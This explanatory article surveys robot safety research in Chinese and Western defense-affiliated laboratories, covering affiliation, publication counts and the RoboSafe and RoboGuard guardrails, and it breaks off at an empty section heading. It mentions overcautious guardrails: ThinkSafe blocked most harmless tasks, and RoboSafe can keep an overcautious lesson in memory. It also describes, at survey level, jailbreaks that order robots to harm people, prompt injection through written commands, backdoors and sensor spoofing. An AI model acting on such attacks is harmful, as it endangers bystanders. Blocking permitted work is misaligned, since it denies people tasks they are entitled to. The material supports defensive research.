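# Robot safety research in defense-affiliated laboratories in China and the West: alignment, military capability and policy

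## What robot safety research is, and which laboratories count as defense-affiliated

Robot safety research is the branch of engineering and computer science concerned with keeping machines that sense and move on their own from breaking down, obeying intruders or hurting people. It grew out of industrial safety and control theory. In the past few years, developers have begun to run robots on the kind of AI model that powers chatbots, and the field now overlaps with AI safety research. Companies and civilian universities publish much of this work, as do laboratories with ties to the armed forces and arms industries of China, the United States and Europe.

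Chinese and Western institutions sometimes work on the same robot safety paper. On July 13, 2026, the journal *Machine Intelligence Research* published a survey of how AI-driven robots fail or come under attack, and how they can be defended. According to TranSpread's press summary, *When AI enters the physical world, safety gets real* (2026), the researchers came from the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, University College London, Minzu University of China and the China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology (CAEIT). All the applications in the summary are peaceful, including warehouse automation and healthcare assistance.

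CAEIT is not an obvious home for such work. It belongs to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), one of ten "military industry groups" under the direct control of the central government, according to the Belt and Road Portal's *China Electronics Technology Group Corporation*, an official Chinese company profile. In a brochure for job applicants the academy, under its Chinese name 中国电子科技集团公司电子科学研究院 (2016), described its mission as building a "strong military" and listed airborne electronic systems among its achievements. It had 58 openings for system designers with doctorates, and for four of them experience in controlling drones, robots or unmanned boats and submarines counted as a qualification. (The Chinese and English names are not literal translations of each other, but the street address in the brochure is the one that OpenSanctions' *China Academy of Electronics and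 Information Technology* gives for CAEIT.)

A technique that stops a forged traffic sign from misleading a delivery van could also stop an enemy decoy from misleading a military vehicle, so a reader cannot tell from the technique which use its inventors had in mind. Their affiliations do not settle the question either, because an arms institute may employ people who simply study robot safety, and a civilian co-author may contribute the idea that an army finds most useful.

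### From a camera image to a movement

Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a body such as a robot arm, a legged robot, a vehicle or a drone. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of factory robots that move along an assembly line and switch from building a sports car to building a light truck, whereas older machines stay in one place and repeat one task. It also notes that Chinese researchers use the term for agents in simulated worlds as well as physical ones, so a Chinese paper on "embodied" AI may not involve a robot.

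Engineers connect AI models to robots in two main ways. A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text. According to *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* (2026), it usually describes the scene and interprets the instruction, while separate planning and control programs work out the motion. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns images and instructions into movement commands itself. *Embodied AI*, a report from the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, traces this approach to RT-2, a 2023 Google DeepMind model. RT-2 generated movement commands the way a chatbot generates words. Each command was a short string of numbers specifying how far to shift and rotate the robot's hand and how far to open its gripper, with 256 possible values for each number.

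Suppose that glare on the lens leads the model to mistake a worker's sleeve for the flap of a cardboard box. A chatbot would produce a wrong caption. In a robot with separate programs, the planner is told that a flap is within reach and plans a grasp. The controller checks that the arm can make the movement but not what the gripper will close on, so the robot grabs the sleeve. With a VLA, there may not even be a written description for a person or a second program to check, unless the designers have added one.

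The same mistake can also turn up in many different machines, because developers rarely train a robot's vision from scratch. They reuse a few standard image encoders, the components that turn pictures into numbers, and *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) warns that weaknesses in these encoders spread to every system built on them. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), at Shandong University, stress that a robot's failures, unlike a chatbot's, have irreversible physical consequences.

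Much of this research concerns machines that are still rare. According to MERICS, China made about 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025, compared with 556,000 industrial robots, most of which are fixed in place and do a single task. The humanoids work mainly in small trials, and many of the impressive videos show robots that follow a script or a remote operator's commands.

### Four meanings of "safety"

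Researchers use the word "safety" for at least four aims, often within one paper. A four-legged robot that carries crates around a depot on spoken orders is reliable if it delivers the right crate in rain, in bad light and with a worn motor. It is robust to tampering if it still does so when somebody tries to make it fail with a forged label, a cloned voice or a hidden trigger planted in its training data. Good performance on one is little evidence of good performance on the other. For example, a vision system that misreads one sign in ten thousand is reliable for most purposes, but an attacker who finds that sign can print copies of it and make the system fail repeatedly.

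Avoiding harm to people is also a separate matter, since a robot can deliver every crate on time and still injure someone on the way. The test is whether bystanders are hurt, and the remedy may well be a slower robot that delivers less.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what the right people intend. If a foreman tells a robot to clear crates from a doorway, it should stack them to one side and not push them down the stairs, though both would clear the doorway. Who the right people are is disputed, because the foreman, the owner of the depot, the workers in the robot's path and the legislature may all want different things. To test alignment, unlike reliability, researchers must take a position on whose intentions count.

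A robot can have some of these four properties and lack others. An armed drone may fly reliably, resist jamming and do exactly what its commander intends, but its purpose is to kill. A robot that shuts down whenever a person comes within ten meters harms nobody, but it is useless in a busy depot.

The field's vocabulary makes these distinctions hard to keep. In Chinese, the word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so a title may refer to accidents, attacks or both. Ma and colleagues, however, treat security, safety and reliability as separate questions, which correspond roughly to the first three aims. In the survey with the CAEIT co-authors, according to TranSpread, "intent alignment" is one of many methods for helping robots interpret ambiguous instructions. This is narrower than the usual sense in AI safety research, which also covers the risk that a system understands an instruction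 but pursues something else. Assurance, another common term, means evidence, by proof or test, that a system will behave within stated limits, and engineers can seek it for any of the four aims.

### A ladder of affiliation

A defense-affiliated institution is a research body that a military or an arms industry runs, supervises, owns or substantially funds. This definition covers very different relationships, so how closely an institution is affiliated matters as much as whether it is affiliated. The table is ordered from the closest military control to the loosest.

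| Tie to the military | China | United States and Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Institute within the armed forces | National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) | US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) |
| Research arm of an arms company | CAEIT, part of CETC | Lockheed Martin's Advanced Technology Laboratories |
| University or institute under a defense ministry or industry regulator | Beihang University | École Polytechnique and the aerospace laboratory ONERA, both in France |
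| Civilian university with a defense laboratory | Xidian University, with its radar signal processing laboratory | MIT, with Lincoln Laboratory; Johns Hopkins University, with its Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) |
| Civilian group with a defense grant | A group under military contract at Peking University, which holds a secrecy credential | The University of Nevada, Reno, leader of a robotics team with Pentagon money |

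The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) reports to the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces (Murphy, 2024, *The Seven Sons of National Defense*). The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) is the US Air Force's own research organization, but it also gives grants to civilian universities, so its name can appear on a paper as an author's employer or only as a funder.

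CETC is hard to classify as simply an arms company. *A Model Company* (Luce, 2012) described it as part military research center, part business and part academic institution, with products ranging from radar arrays to washing machines, though most went to state and military customers. Unlike Lockheed Martin, which belongs to private shareholders, CETC belongs to the state, and this affects its terms of employment. In its 2016 brochure, CETC's electronic science research institute (中国电子科技集团公司电子科学研究院) offered new doctoral graduates public-sector posts with the right to live in Beijing, and offered those with a master's degree company contracts without that right.

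Beihang, an aeronautics university in Beijing, is one of the Seven Sons of National Defense, seven Chinese universities with historic and continuing ties to the defense industry. The other six are Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. They are neither ordinary civilian universities nor military academies, which Murphy attributes to the Soviet model that China adopted after 1949, under which ministries had their own universities. In 1961 a commission for defense science and industry took charge of the original seven, two of which have since been replaced. A 1999 reform ended ministry control of most such universities, but not of these. Since 2008 they have answered to the Ministry of Industry and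 Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees the defense industry and also regulates civilian telecommunications and software.

As their supervisor, MIIT funds the seven universities, sends officials to their leadership meetings and has a say in who runs them. At Beihang, it decided on the appointment of a vice president. In 2016, the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), an agency under MIIT, called the seven "military engineering universities" and announced that it concentrated its support for higher education on them. Murphy could not establish what this support consists of, but he reports that a disproportionate share of the universities' graduates go to work for defense contractors.

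The American universities in the table are tied to the military through separate laboratories. MIT operates Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research and development center, for the Department of Defense. APL is a division of Johns Hopkins with long-term status as a research center for the same department. Both laboratories work mostly on national security, but a robotics professor on the main campus may have nothing to do with either, so calling that professor's work defense-affiliated because of the university's name would be misleading.

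Xidian is harder to classify and could reasonably be placed one step higher. It is a public university with a defense laboratory, but SASTIND has also formally overseen it since 2008, according to Kharon's *Understanding Ties Between China's Research Institutions and the PLA*, a commercial risk analysis. The analysis also reports that Xidian has won at least seven bids for government equipment research since 2020.

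Defense ties are hardest to see when they consist of single grants. DARPA, the Pentagon's research funding agency, paid a team led by the Nevada group to send walking and flying robots through tunnels and caves in a public contest. In China, by contrast, such ties often have to be inferred from a university's credentials. The *China Defence Universities Tracker*, a database from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), classes Peking University as "civilian" but also records that it holds a "secret" security credential. According to Murphy, more than 150 Chinese universities have credentials for confidential weapons research. A credential makes a university eligible for military contracts but does not show that any particular robotics group has such a contract.

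Governments do not always distinguish between these degrees of affiliation. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Named Research Organizations* (2024) alphabetically lists institutions with ties to foreign military or state security bodies, including NUDT, Beihang and CAEIT, without indicating how they differ. The China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), a US Air Force research center, does sort Chinese institutions by type in its database and gives the Seven Sons their own category.

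### Where the two systems do not match

China's industry ministry funds Beihang, a large general university, influences the choice of its leaders and oversees the arms industry. The United States has no equivalent arrangement. France comes closer, since its armed forces ministry supervises École Polytechnique. China, in turn, has no exact counterpart to Lincoln Laboratory, a military laboratory that MIT, a private university, runs under a contract either side can decline to renew. A Chinese university cannot leave its supervising ministry in this way. MIT ended a similar tie in 1973, when student protests led it to give up the laboratory that had designed missile guidance systems, which became the independent Draper Laboratory.

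The ladder ranks institutions by who controls them, not by how much of their work is military. Lincoln Laboratory ranks below Beihang, although a far larger share of Lincoln's research is for defense. Murphy leaves a comparison between Chinese universities and American universities with defense funding to future work, so little evidence supports any claim that one country's laboratories are "more military" than the other's.

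Military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing research, people and industry between the civilian and military sectors, makes it harder still to decide which Chinese laboratories count as defense-affiliated. The idea is older than Xi Jinping's rule, but Xi has raised its importance, and MIIT has a department to promote it. The policy does not seem to make every Chinese laboratory in effect a military one, since the aim of joining the two sectors implies that they are still partly separate. MERICS observes that many Chinese robotics firms try to keep their distance from non-civilian uses, though it expects them to find this harder as the policy takes hold.

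A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses, regardless of any policy. Export law uses the term more narrowly, for items on a control list. In the ordinary sense, almost every method for making robots safer is dual-use, because armies also want robots that avoid crashes, resist tampering and follow orders. Knowing that a method is dual-use, or who an author's employer is, does little to establish whether the published work advances the alignment of robots with human intentions, the capability of armed forces, or both. If the work advances alignment, it also matters whose intentions the robots are aligned with.

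## What publication records show about who does this work

Every published paper names its authors and their employers, and most also name who funded the research. This information is public in both China and the West, so anyone can use it to find out who works on robot safety and on which topics. But anyone counting the papers has to decide which ones belong to the field, which employers have ties to an army or an arms industry, and how to divide credit among authors in several countries. These decisions can greatly change the results.

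### A survey with Chinese and British grants

*Embodied Intelligence Security with Vision-language Models*, a July 2026 survey, reviews existing research on robots that run on vision-language or vision-language-action models. Researchers from University College London (UCL) and three Chinese institutions, including CAEIT, the academy of the arms company CETC, wrote it. According to TranSpread, the survey covers four robot functions (seeing, planning, following instructions and dealing with people) and traces how a fault in one leads to a fault in the next.

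Some of these faults can occur without an attacker. A model may describe objects that are not there because its training data is biased or because it matches images to words badly. An attacker can also cause faults deliberately by forging a sign, cloning a voice or making an adversarial perturbation, a change to an image that a person would overlook but that makes the model misread the scene. A backdoor is a trigger that somebody hides in the model during training, and a jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses the model's safety rules. The survey also treats privacy as a security matter, since footage from a robot that is always filming reveals who lives in a house, what they own and how they behave with one another.

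The defenses include filters to catch hallucinated objects, and watermarks and records of origin to expose forgeries. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without reading it, protects privacy, and other safeguards cover navigation, communications and physical control. The authors conclude that no single filter is enough and that protection must cover every stage from sensor to motor. They also want people to oversee critical decisions, and robots to recognize when they are uncertain and fall back on safe behavior. The article appeared in a special issue on the security and ethics of generative AI, which fits the peaceful applications that TranSpread lists.

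The grants are civilian too. Three came from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, one from a priority program of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and one from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder. None came from a defense ministry or CETC. The paper would therefore turn up in a search for military employers but not in a search for military funders.

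The record shows that people with a British public grant and people on a Chinese arms company's payroll openly wrote a paper together, but not that the British taxpayer funded the company. The acknowledgment lists grants that "partially supported" the survey as a whole, without matching them to authors. Most likely the EPSRC money went to UCL and CAEIT paid its own staff, but this is a guess. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where some of the authors work, also sponsors the journal, which Springer publishes, so the article's appearance there is little sign of interest from outside the group that wrote it.

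### Thirty-eight authors in five places

*Safety in Embodied AI*, which a team led by Fudan University in Shanghai released in May 2026, is a much larger survey. It draws on more than 500 papers, but not all of them are about robot safety, because the team included general research on vision and language models that it considered relevant to robots.

The survey sorts the research by five layers of a robot's software: perception; cognition; planning; action and interaction; and an outer "agentic" layer of memory, tools and self-modification. Each layer adds an ability and new ways to attack the machine. An attacker can do little to a face-recognition lock except show it a misleading face. A museum guide robot also understands speech, so an attacker can try to manipulate it through speech, and a driverless car makes plans that an attacker can try to divert. Errors in the inner layers spread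 outward. In one experiment the survey describes, researchers delayed a laser scanner's data by a single frame, so that it no longer matched the camera's, and the system's accuracy at detecting objects in three dimensions fell by 88.5 percent.

Most of the defenses either expose a model to attacks during training or check its inputs and outputs while it runs, but their coverage is uneven. The survey's table on hidden triggers in robot control lists 15 attacks and one defense, and the survey identifies no dedicated defense against such triggers in speech recognition or 3D perception.

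The survey's introduction and its chapters on the five layers do not mention military use, but some of the topics would interest an army. The survey lists 20 ways to deceive or jam the sensors a machine uses to track its position and movement, six of which target satellite navigation. It also describes a garment with separate patterns for ordinary and thermal cameras, which fools detectors that use both. A soldier might want to wear one to avoid detection, and a carmaker would want to make sure its vehicles still detect anyone wearing one. The survey includes "surveillance failure" and misread traffic signs among the dangers of attacks on vision, but does not specify who is conducting the surveillance or on whom.

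The survey covers alignment much less than robustness to tampering. Its tables list more than 40 entries on defending robot controllers against adversarial attack and six under "embodied alignment". Four of those six are listed as designed for software agents, not robots. One of the other two deals with hallucination, a perception failure that has little to do with whose intentions a robot serves. The boundaries between the survey's categories are debatable, but a great many entries would have to be reclassified to make alignment the main subject of this literature.

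The survey's author list shows why it is hard to assign research to countries. Half of the 38 authors work at Fudan, and the University of Illinois, Berkeley and Johns Hopkins have one each. Bibliometricians, who study publications statistically, often use "whole counting", which credits every participating country with a full paper. Alternatively, they split the credit by institution or by author. The table shows this survey's credit under all three methods.

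| Place | Whole counting | Share of 13 institutions | Share of 38 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 1 paper | 5 (38%) | 23 (61%) |
| Hong Kong | 1 paper | 1 (8%) | 4 (11%) |
| Singapore | 1 paper | 2 (15%) | 4 (11%) |
| Australia | 1 paper | 2 (15%) | 4 (11%) |
| United States | 1 paper | 3 (23%) | 3 (8%) |

The United States gets as much credit as mainland China under whole counting, but only about an eighth as much when credit is divided by author. None of the methods is wrong, but "American universities co-wrote the survey" gives a very different impression from "three of the 38 authors work in the United States".

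Even the count of 13 is slightly high, because all six authors who list the Shanghai Innovation Institute also list Fudan.

### What the available counts measure

Liu, Guo and colleagues at Wuhan University made a more systematic count in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers research on robots that run on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They started with two earlier surveys, checked them against several others and added newer work up to August 15, 2026. They collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defenses.

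The apparent balance between attacks and defenses in these totals depends on defenses that their inventors may never have tried on this kind of robot. Liu and colleagues graded each record by how directly it concerned such robots, and the core group contained 50 attacks and 36 defenses. Another 22 defenses came from adjacent research, such as work on autonomous driving, that seemed likely to transfer.

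The Wuhan team classified each attack by where the attacker first gets in, not by where the damage occurs. Suppose somebody sticks a written command on a wall, and a robot reads it correctly but wrongly treats it as an order and hits a shelf. The team would classify this as an attack through the physical environment, because nobody touched the motors. By this measure, attack research concentrates on cameras and other sensors and on the interface that turns a plan into movement, while defense research focuses on the last steps before the robot moves. Few papers deal with a robot's long-term memory, the networks and software that link its parts, or messages between robots.

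Liu and colleagues warn that such numbers measure attention, not danger. A more basic problem for determining who does the work is that the coding fields they list omit the authors' employers, countries and funders. The fields include the year, the type of model, the method of attack and whether anyone tested it in the real world.

Another search of roughly the same field produced a different mix of papers. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most concern physical safety, such as how a humanoid can avoid collisions or cope with a fall, and fewer deal with cybersecurity. Liu and colleagues looked only for security research and included papers not yet peer-reviewed. A university with excellent mechanical engineers might therefore rank high in a count based on Sárosi's studies but be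 missing from one based on the Wuhan records.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at the National University of Singapore, Monash University and Peking University, labels each of the systems and safety papers in its overview figures with the affiliation of the corresponding author, who handles inquiries about the paper. Listing one affiliation per paper is convenient but badly suited to finding defense ties. CAEIT, for example, would drop out of the record of the July survey unless the corresponding author worked there. Li and colleagues also discuss six settings in which people use such robots, from driving to healthcare. None is military, although "outdoor and field deployment" comes close to the conditions in which armies operate.

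The Fudan-led team keeps a public list of papers to which anyone can propose additions. According to *Safety in Embodied AI*, the team accepts a paper if it involves safety in at least one layer of a robot's software. Open submissions make the list more complete over time, but they also favor groups that submit their own work. The survey's tables have columns for the method, the year and the system under attack, but not for the institution. RoboSafe, for example, is listed as a defense for robot planners, but a reader would have to look up the paper to find out who built it.

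None of these counts isolates defense-affiliated robot safety work, so they cannot show what share of the research Chinese defense universities produce, or whether Western defense laboratories produce more or less. The Wuhan records would be a reasonable basis for such a count. A small team could look up each author's employer for the 119 papers, check the employers against a database such as CASI's, and publish the results under several definitions of "defense-affiliated". The team would still need to read the papers, because automatic name matching produces false matches and misses real ones.

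### Where defense-affiliated authors appear

Without a count, individual papers still give some idea of the range of topics. *IS-Bench*, by Lu, Chen and colleagues, tests whether robots recognize hazards while doing household chores. Two of the eight authors work at the School of Software at Beihang, one of the Seven Sons of National Defense. The authors object to tests that look only at how a task ends, because a robot can finish a chore after doing something dangerous on the way. For instance, if a robot wipes a kitchen counter next to a lit burner, a photograph of the clean counter will not show the risk.

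Beijing Institute of Technology, another of the Seven Sons, houses the National Key Laboratory of Autonomous Intelligent Unmanned Systems. The laboratory and five other institutions contributed to *Multi-agent embodied AI*, a general review by Feng, Xue and colleagues of advances in robots and other embodied agents that work in groups. The other institutions are Nanjing University, Xi'an Jiaotong University, Zhejiang University, Tongji University and the Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The review's title and opening present it as work on what such systems can do, not as safety research. Counting every "embodied AI" paper from defense-affiliated universities as a safety paper would include it by mistake.

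The Fudan-led survey includes work linked to Western defense laboratories, although it does not point out the links. One of the defenses it lists, Chimera, adds a code to civilian GPS signals that ties them to the moment of transmission, so that a receiver can detect a recording played back later. The US Air Force Research Laboratory helped to develop it. Two other entries use data from Jammertest, an annual event in northern Norway where the organizers, including the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, jam and forge satellite signals so that engineers can test their equipment. A search for robot safety papers with military authors would not be an obvious way to find either link, and the Norwegian link is to the test site, not to the people who wrote the papers.

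In this handful of papers, the Western examples look more military than the Chinese ones. The Western work includes protecting satellite navigation, a long-standing concern of armed forces, while Beihang's co-authors address robot safety in kitchens. Fudan's authors chose the Western papers for their relevance to civilian robots, and a different selection could easily reverse this impression.

The definition of affiliation matters at least as much as the choice of papers. A narrow definition might cover military institutes, arms companies and universities under a defense ministry or defense industry regulator. A broad one might add every university with a separate defense laboratory or a credential for secret research. The table applies both definitions to five publications.

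| Publication | Example of a defense tie | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 survey summarized by TranSpread | CAEIT, an arms company's academy | Yes | Yes |
| Lu and colleagues | Beihang, one of the Seven Sons | Yes | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues | Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons | Yes | Yes |
| *Safety in Embodied AI* | Johns Hopkins, which has the Applied Physics Laboratory | No | Yes |
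| Li and colleagues | Peking University, which holds a secrecy credential | No | Yes |

Three of the five publications count as defense-affiliated under the narrow definition, and all five do under the broad one. The five are not a representative sample, so these proportions can't be generalized. The last two rows show the problem with the broad definition. It would count the Fudan-led survey as defense-affiliated because of a single author from Johns Hopkins, although that author's entry names the university as a whole and not the Applied Physics Laboratory. The narrow definition, by contrast, would miss a civilian group that depends on a military grant.

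### Secrecy, job titles and later use

Military laboratories publish only what their superiors allow. An institute that classifies its best work on robots will seem less active than it is, and this bias is probably greatest for institutes such as the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the armed forces. A low paper count is therefore weak evidence that little work is going on. For example, Liu and colleagues found few papers on attacks against messages between robots, a subject that matters to any army that wants to fly drones in swarms. The reason could be secrecy or, more simply, that few teams of robots run on foundation models yet, so there has been little to attack.

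Bylines also show little about who did what. In the household robot paper, seven of the eight authors list the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and one of the two Beihang authors gives an email address at the Shanghai laboratory. This suggests, but does not prove, that the Shanghai laboratory was the center of the project and that Beihang's role was smaller than its place on the title page implies. The entry for Feng and colleagues' review on Xi'an Jiaotong University's website lists ten authors and six institutions without matching them, so it does not show whether the defense-affiliated laboratory contributed the main ideas or one chapter.

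Institution names can also be too coarse. One author of the Fudan-led survey lists only "Chinese Academy of Sciences", which has more than a hundred institutes. *Annie* (2025), a paper on how tampering with a robot's camera images can lead to unsafe movements, is more precise about its Chinese partners, one of which was the academy's Institute of Automation. Its American affiliations are the University of Texas at Dallas and the Georgia Institute of Technology. Georgia Tech also has a research institute that works for the Pentagon, but the affiliations listed in the paper don't connect the authors with it. Official lists of risky institutions, including the US government's, have the same limitation because they name organizations and not the people or projects inside them.

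Finally, publication records don't show how research is used after it is published. Scopus lists seven citations for the review of multi-agent embodied AI, but a citation shows only that another author mentioned the paper. An engineer who reads about a defense against forged images and builds it into an arms company's drone or a hospital robot has no reason to cite anything.

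## Experiments on guardrails for robots run by language models

Experiments can show whether a defense for robots works, at least under the test conditions, while publication records show only who proposed it. The most useful experiments for comparing Chinese and Western work test runtime guardrails, which are programs that check the plans or actions of a robot's AI planner and block or change dangerous ones. A guardrail leaves the planner unchanged, so one team can test another team's guardrail on its own robot.

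Two well-documented guardrails are RoboSafe and RoboGuard. Researchers at Beihang, one of China's Seven Sons defense universities, built RoboSafe with five partner institutions. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University built RoboGuard, partly with U.S. military funding. In October 2026, a third team, based in Hong Kong and Beijing, tested both on the same household tasks and got much worse results than the developers had.

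A guardrail should stop a robot from hurting people without stopping it from doing its job. A program that blocked every action would get a perfect safety score, so the score means little unless harmless tasks are scored too. In *RoboJailBench*, Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier work on defending robots against jailbreaks for measuring only how many attacks succeeded and not whether the robot could still carry out safe commands.

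### How RoboSafe checks an action

Whether a command is dangerous can depend on the robot's surroundings. *RoboSafe* (2025) gives the example of a command to turn on a microwave, which is safe if there is food inside but not if there is a metal fork. A list of forbidden commands cannot catch this kind of danger. Other dangers arise over a sequence of actions, as when a robot turns on a stove and never turns it off.

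RoboSafe uses the user's instruction, the robot's current surroundings and the planner's proposed next action, but has no access to the planner's inner workings. A separate vision-language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, does the reasoning. It draws on a short-term memory of the steps in the current task and a long-term memory of lessons about danger. The team had a language model write the first eight lessons from simulated examples. Each lesson contains a written explanation of why an action is dangerous in a particular situation and a test that a computer can run, such as whether the robot is holding a knife, a fork or a hammer.

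Before each action, RoboSafe first looks back at the recent steps. At the start of the task, the model has read the instruction and written down any rules about timing that it implies. There are three kinds:

- A prerequisite rule requires one action to come before another. The robot must take the fork out before it starts the microwave.
- An obligation rule requires a follow-up within a set number of steps. The robot must turn off the stove within two steps of turning it on.
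- An adjacency rule requires the follow-up to be the very next action, because even one step in between would be unsafe.

If the robot is about to break one of these rules, RoboSafe replans by inserting the missing action, then lets the robot return to its original task.

RoboSafe then checks the proposed action before the robot carries it out. The model lists the visible objects with their condition and material, and the program retrieves the three most relevant lessons from the long-term memory. Similarity between the actions counts for 60 percent of the relevance score and similarity between the situations for 40 percent. The score is also adjusted because harmless examples are much more common than dangerous ones. The model uses the lessons to write new tests for the proposed action, and an ordinary Python program runs them. If any test detects a danger, RoboSafe blocks the action.

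In slightly simplified notation, the decision formula is:

F(a | o, K) ∨ B(a | Ψ, H)

Here *a* is the proposed action, *o* is what the robot observes, *K* is the set of retrieved lessons, Ψ is the set of timing rules that apply and *H* is the history of recent steps. F is the forward check and B is the backward check, and each equals 1 if it detects a danger and 0 otherwise. The symbol ∨ means "or", so RoboSafe intervenes if either check detects a danger.

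Suppose the planner proposes to start a microwave with a metal fork inside. The model notes that the fork is metal and where it is. It uses these facts and a retrieved lesson against microwaving metal to write a test for metal objects in the microwave. The test detects the fork, so F equals 1. The formula then equals 1 whatever the value of B, and RoboSafe blocks the action. If the microwave contained only soup, F would be 0.

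The backward check would apply if the user had asked the robot to take out the fork and then heat the soup. The model would have written a prerequisite rule as soon as it read this instruction. If the planner tried to start the microwave first, the history would contain no step in which the robot removed the fork, so B would equal 1. RoboSafe would then make the robot take out the fork, after which both checks would give 0 and the microwave could start.

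Only the last step of this logic, which the team calls "verifiable", is mechanical. The Python program runs each test correctly, but a language model writes the test and describes the scene. If the model mistakes the fork for a plastic spoon, the program will report that there is no metal. The long-term memory has a similar weakness, because RoboSafe adds a new lesson whenever the lesson's code runs without an error, even if the lesson is wrong. An overcautious lesson could therefore stay in memory and influence later decisions.

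### What the Beihang team found

The team tested RoboSafe in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms, on tasks from *SafeAgentBench* (2024), which contains 450 hazardous household tasks and 300 safe ones. The team attached the guardrail to three planner designs, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The project, led from a Chinese defense university, relied on American models for both the planner and the guardrail.

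Without a guardrail, the planners carried out 84.11 percent of the hazardous plans in the main test. With RoboSafe the average fell to 4.78 percent, and it was 5.22 percent when the team added a set of jailbreak prompts. The paper's abstract reports a 36.8 percent reduction in risk compared with "leading baselines". This matches the relative difference between RoboSafe and its strongest competitor, ThinkSafe, which let through 7.56 percent. The absolute difference was 2.78 percentage points.

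RoboSafe's advantage over ThinkSafe was far greater on harmless tasks. Planners completed 96.22 percent of these tasks without a guardrail, 89.00 percent with RoboSafe and only 24.11 percent with ThinkSafe. RoboSafe lowered the completion rate by about seven points, which the team describes as maintaining "near-original task performance."

Long tasks were harder. RoboSafe raised the share for which the planners produced a safe plan from 10 percent to 36.67 percent, far more than any competing guardrail did, but nearly two thirds of the tasks still had no safe plan.

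The results look somewhat better than they are, for two reasons. The team tried several models and weightings for the guardrail, and the best combination's scores are identical to the main results for the same planner, which suggests that the team chose the settings on the same tasks it used for evaluation. The team also measured a run time of 0.15 seconds with RoboSafe and 0.13 seconds without it. The extra 0.02 seconds is too short for a large vision-language model to examine a scene and write a test, so the measurement probably leaves out most of the reasoning.

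The team also tried RoboSafe on a small physical robot arm with six joints, a suction pump and a camera. RoboSafe stopped the arm from swinging a knife around in one scene and from dropping a wooden cube on a person lying on the platform in the other. Both times, the arm had already picked up the object. The paper describes these as case studies and gives no number of trials, so they show that the software can run on a physical robot but not how often it works.

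### How RoboGuard turns rules into logic

RoboGuard starts from a few general rules in plain English. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) gave it three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone and avoid potentially hazardous areas. An engineer also supplies a list of the commands the robot understands. As the robot explores, it builds a map as a network of places it can drive to and objects it can reach from them.

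A language model reads the rules and the map and works out step by step what the rules mean in this particular place. It writes its conclusions in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen always, eventually or never. If a person is standing in region 1, for example, the model might write:

G(!goto(region_1))

G means "always" and the exclamation mark means "not", so the robot must never drive to region 1. The robot may need to pass through a doorway, so the rule against blocking one is G(goto(door) → F(!goto(door))), where F means "eventually". If the robot goes to the door, it must later move away from it.

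RoboGuard joins all the constraints into one formula, φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ, where ∧ means "and". The remaining steps use no language model. A conventional program translates the planner's proposal into the same notation and checks it step by step against the formula. If the proposal satisfies the formula, the robot may go ahead. Otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes behavior that does.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that this second stage always produces a plan that is safe according to the formula, whatever the planner proposes. The proof does not guarantee that the formula contains the right constraints. If the map omits a person, no constraint will protect them, and if the model fails to identify a hammer as a potential weapon, the robot may fetch it for an attacker. The researchers acknowledge both problems and trace the failures in their own tests to constraints that the model missed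 or got wrong.

In both RoboGuard and RoboSafe, a language model writes the tests and a conventional program applies them. RoboGuard's model never receives the user's request, so a manipulative prompt cannot reach it directly, whereas RoboSafe's model uses the instruction to write its timing rules.

### RoboGuard's results and funders

The Pennsylvania team chose seven kinds of harmful behavior, such as driving into a person, blocking an emergency exit or carrying a bomb to someone. It worded each in ten ways and tested every version on three types of simulated map, based on real offices and the grounds of an office park. The strongest jailbreak prepared in advance succeeded in 92.3 percent of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3 percent with it. When the attacker could also see the map and the guardrail's internal rules, the rate was 5.2 percent. The robot completed all the safe tasks with and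 without the guardrail.

Attacks succeeded much less often when the language model reasoned step by step before writing the constraints. In a separate test on the office maps, the success rate was 4.3 percent with this reasoning, 12.8 percent when the model had to write the constraints straight away, and 25.7 percent when the team also made its output more random. The mathematical guarantee was the same in every version.

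The team then put the software on a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner. The jailbreak worked for all 35 harmful orders without RoboGuard and for none with it. In one run, the order was to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore while the map showed nobody, then generated a constraint once a person appeared.

The robot also completed all ten safe tasks that the team gave it, but ten is a small sample. A guardrail that blocked one safe order in ten on average would still have about a one in three chance of blocking none of these ten.

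The paper's first page lists two military funders, DARPA (through a program called SAFRON) and the US Army Research Laboratory (through a research alliance on teams of intelligent machines). The remaining support came from a National Science Foundation fellowship and an AI institute that the foundation funds. The RoboSafe paper lists no funders.

### Six guardrails on the same robot

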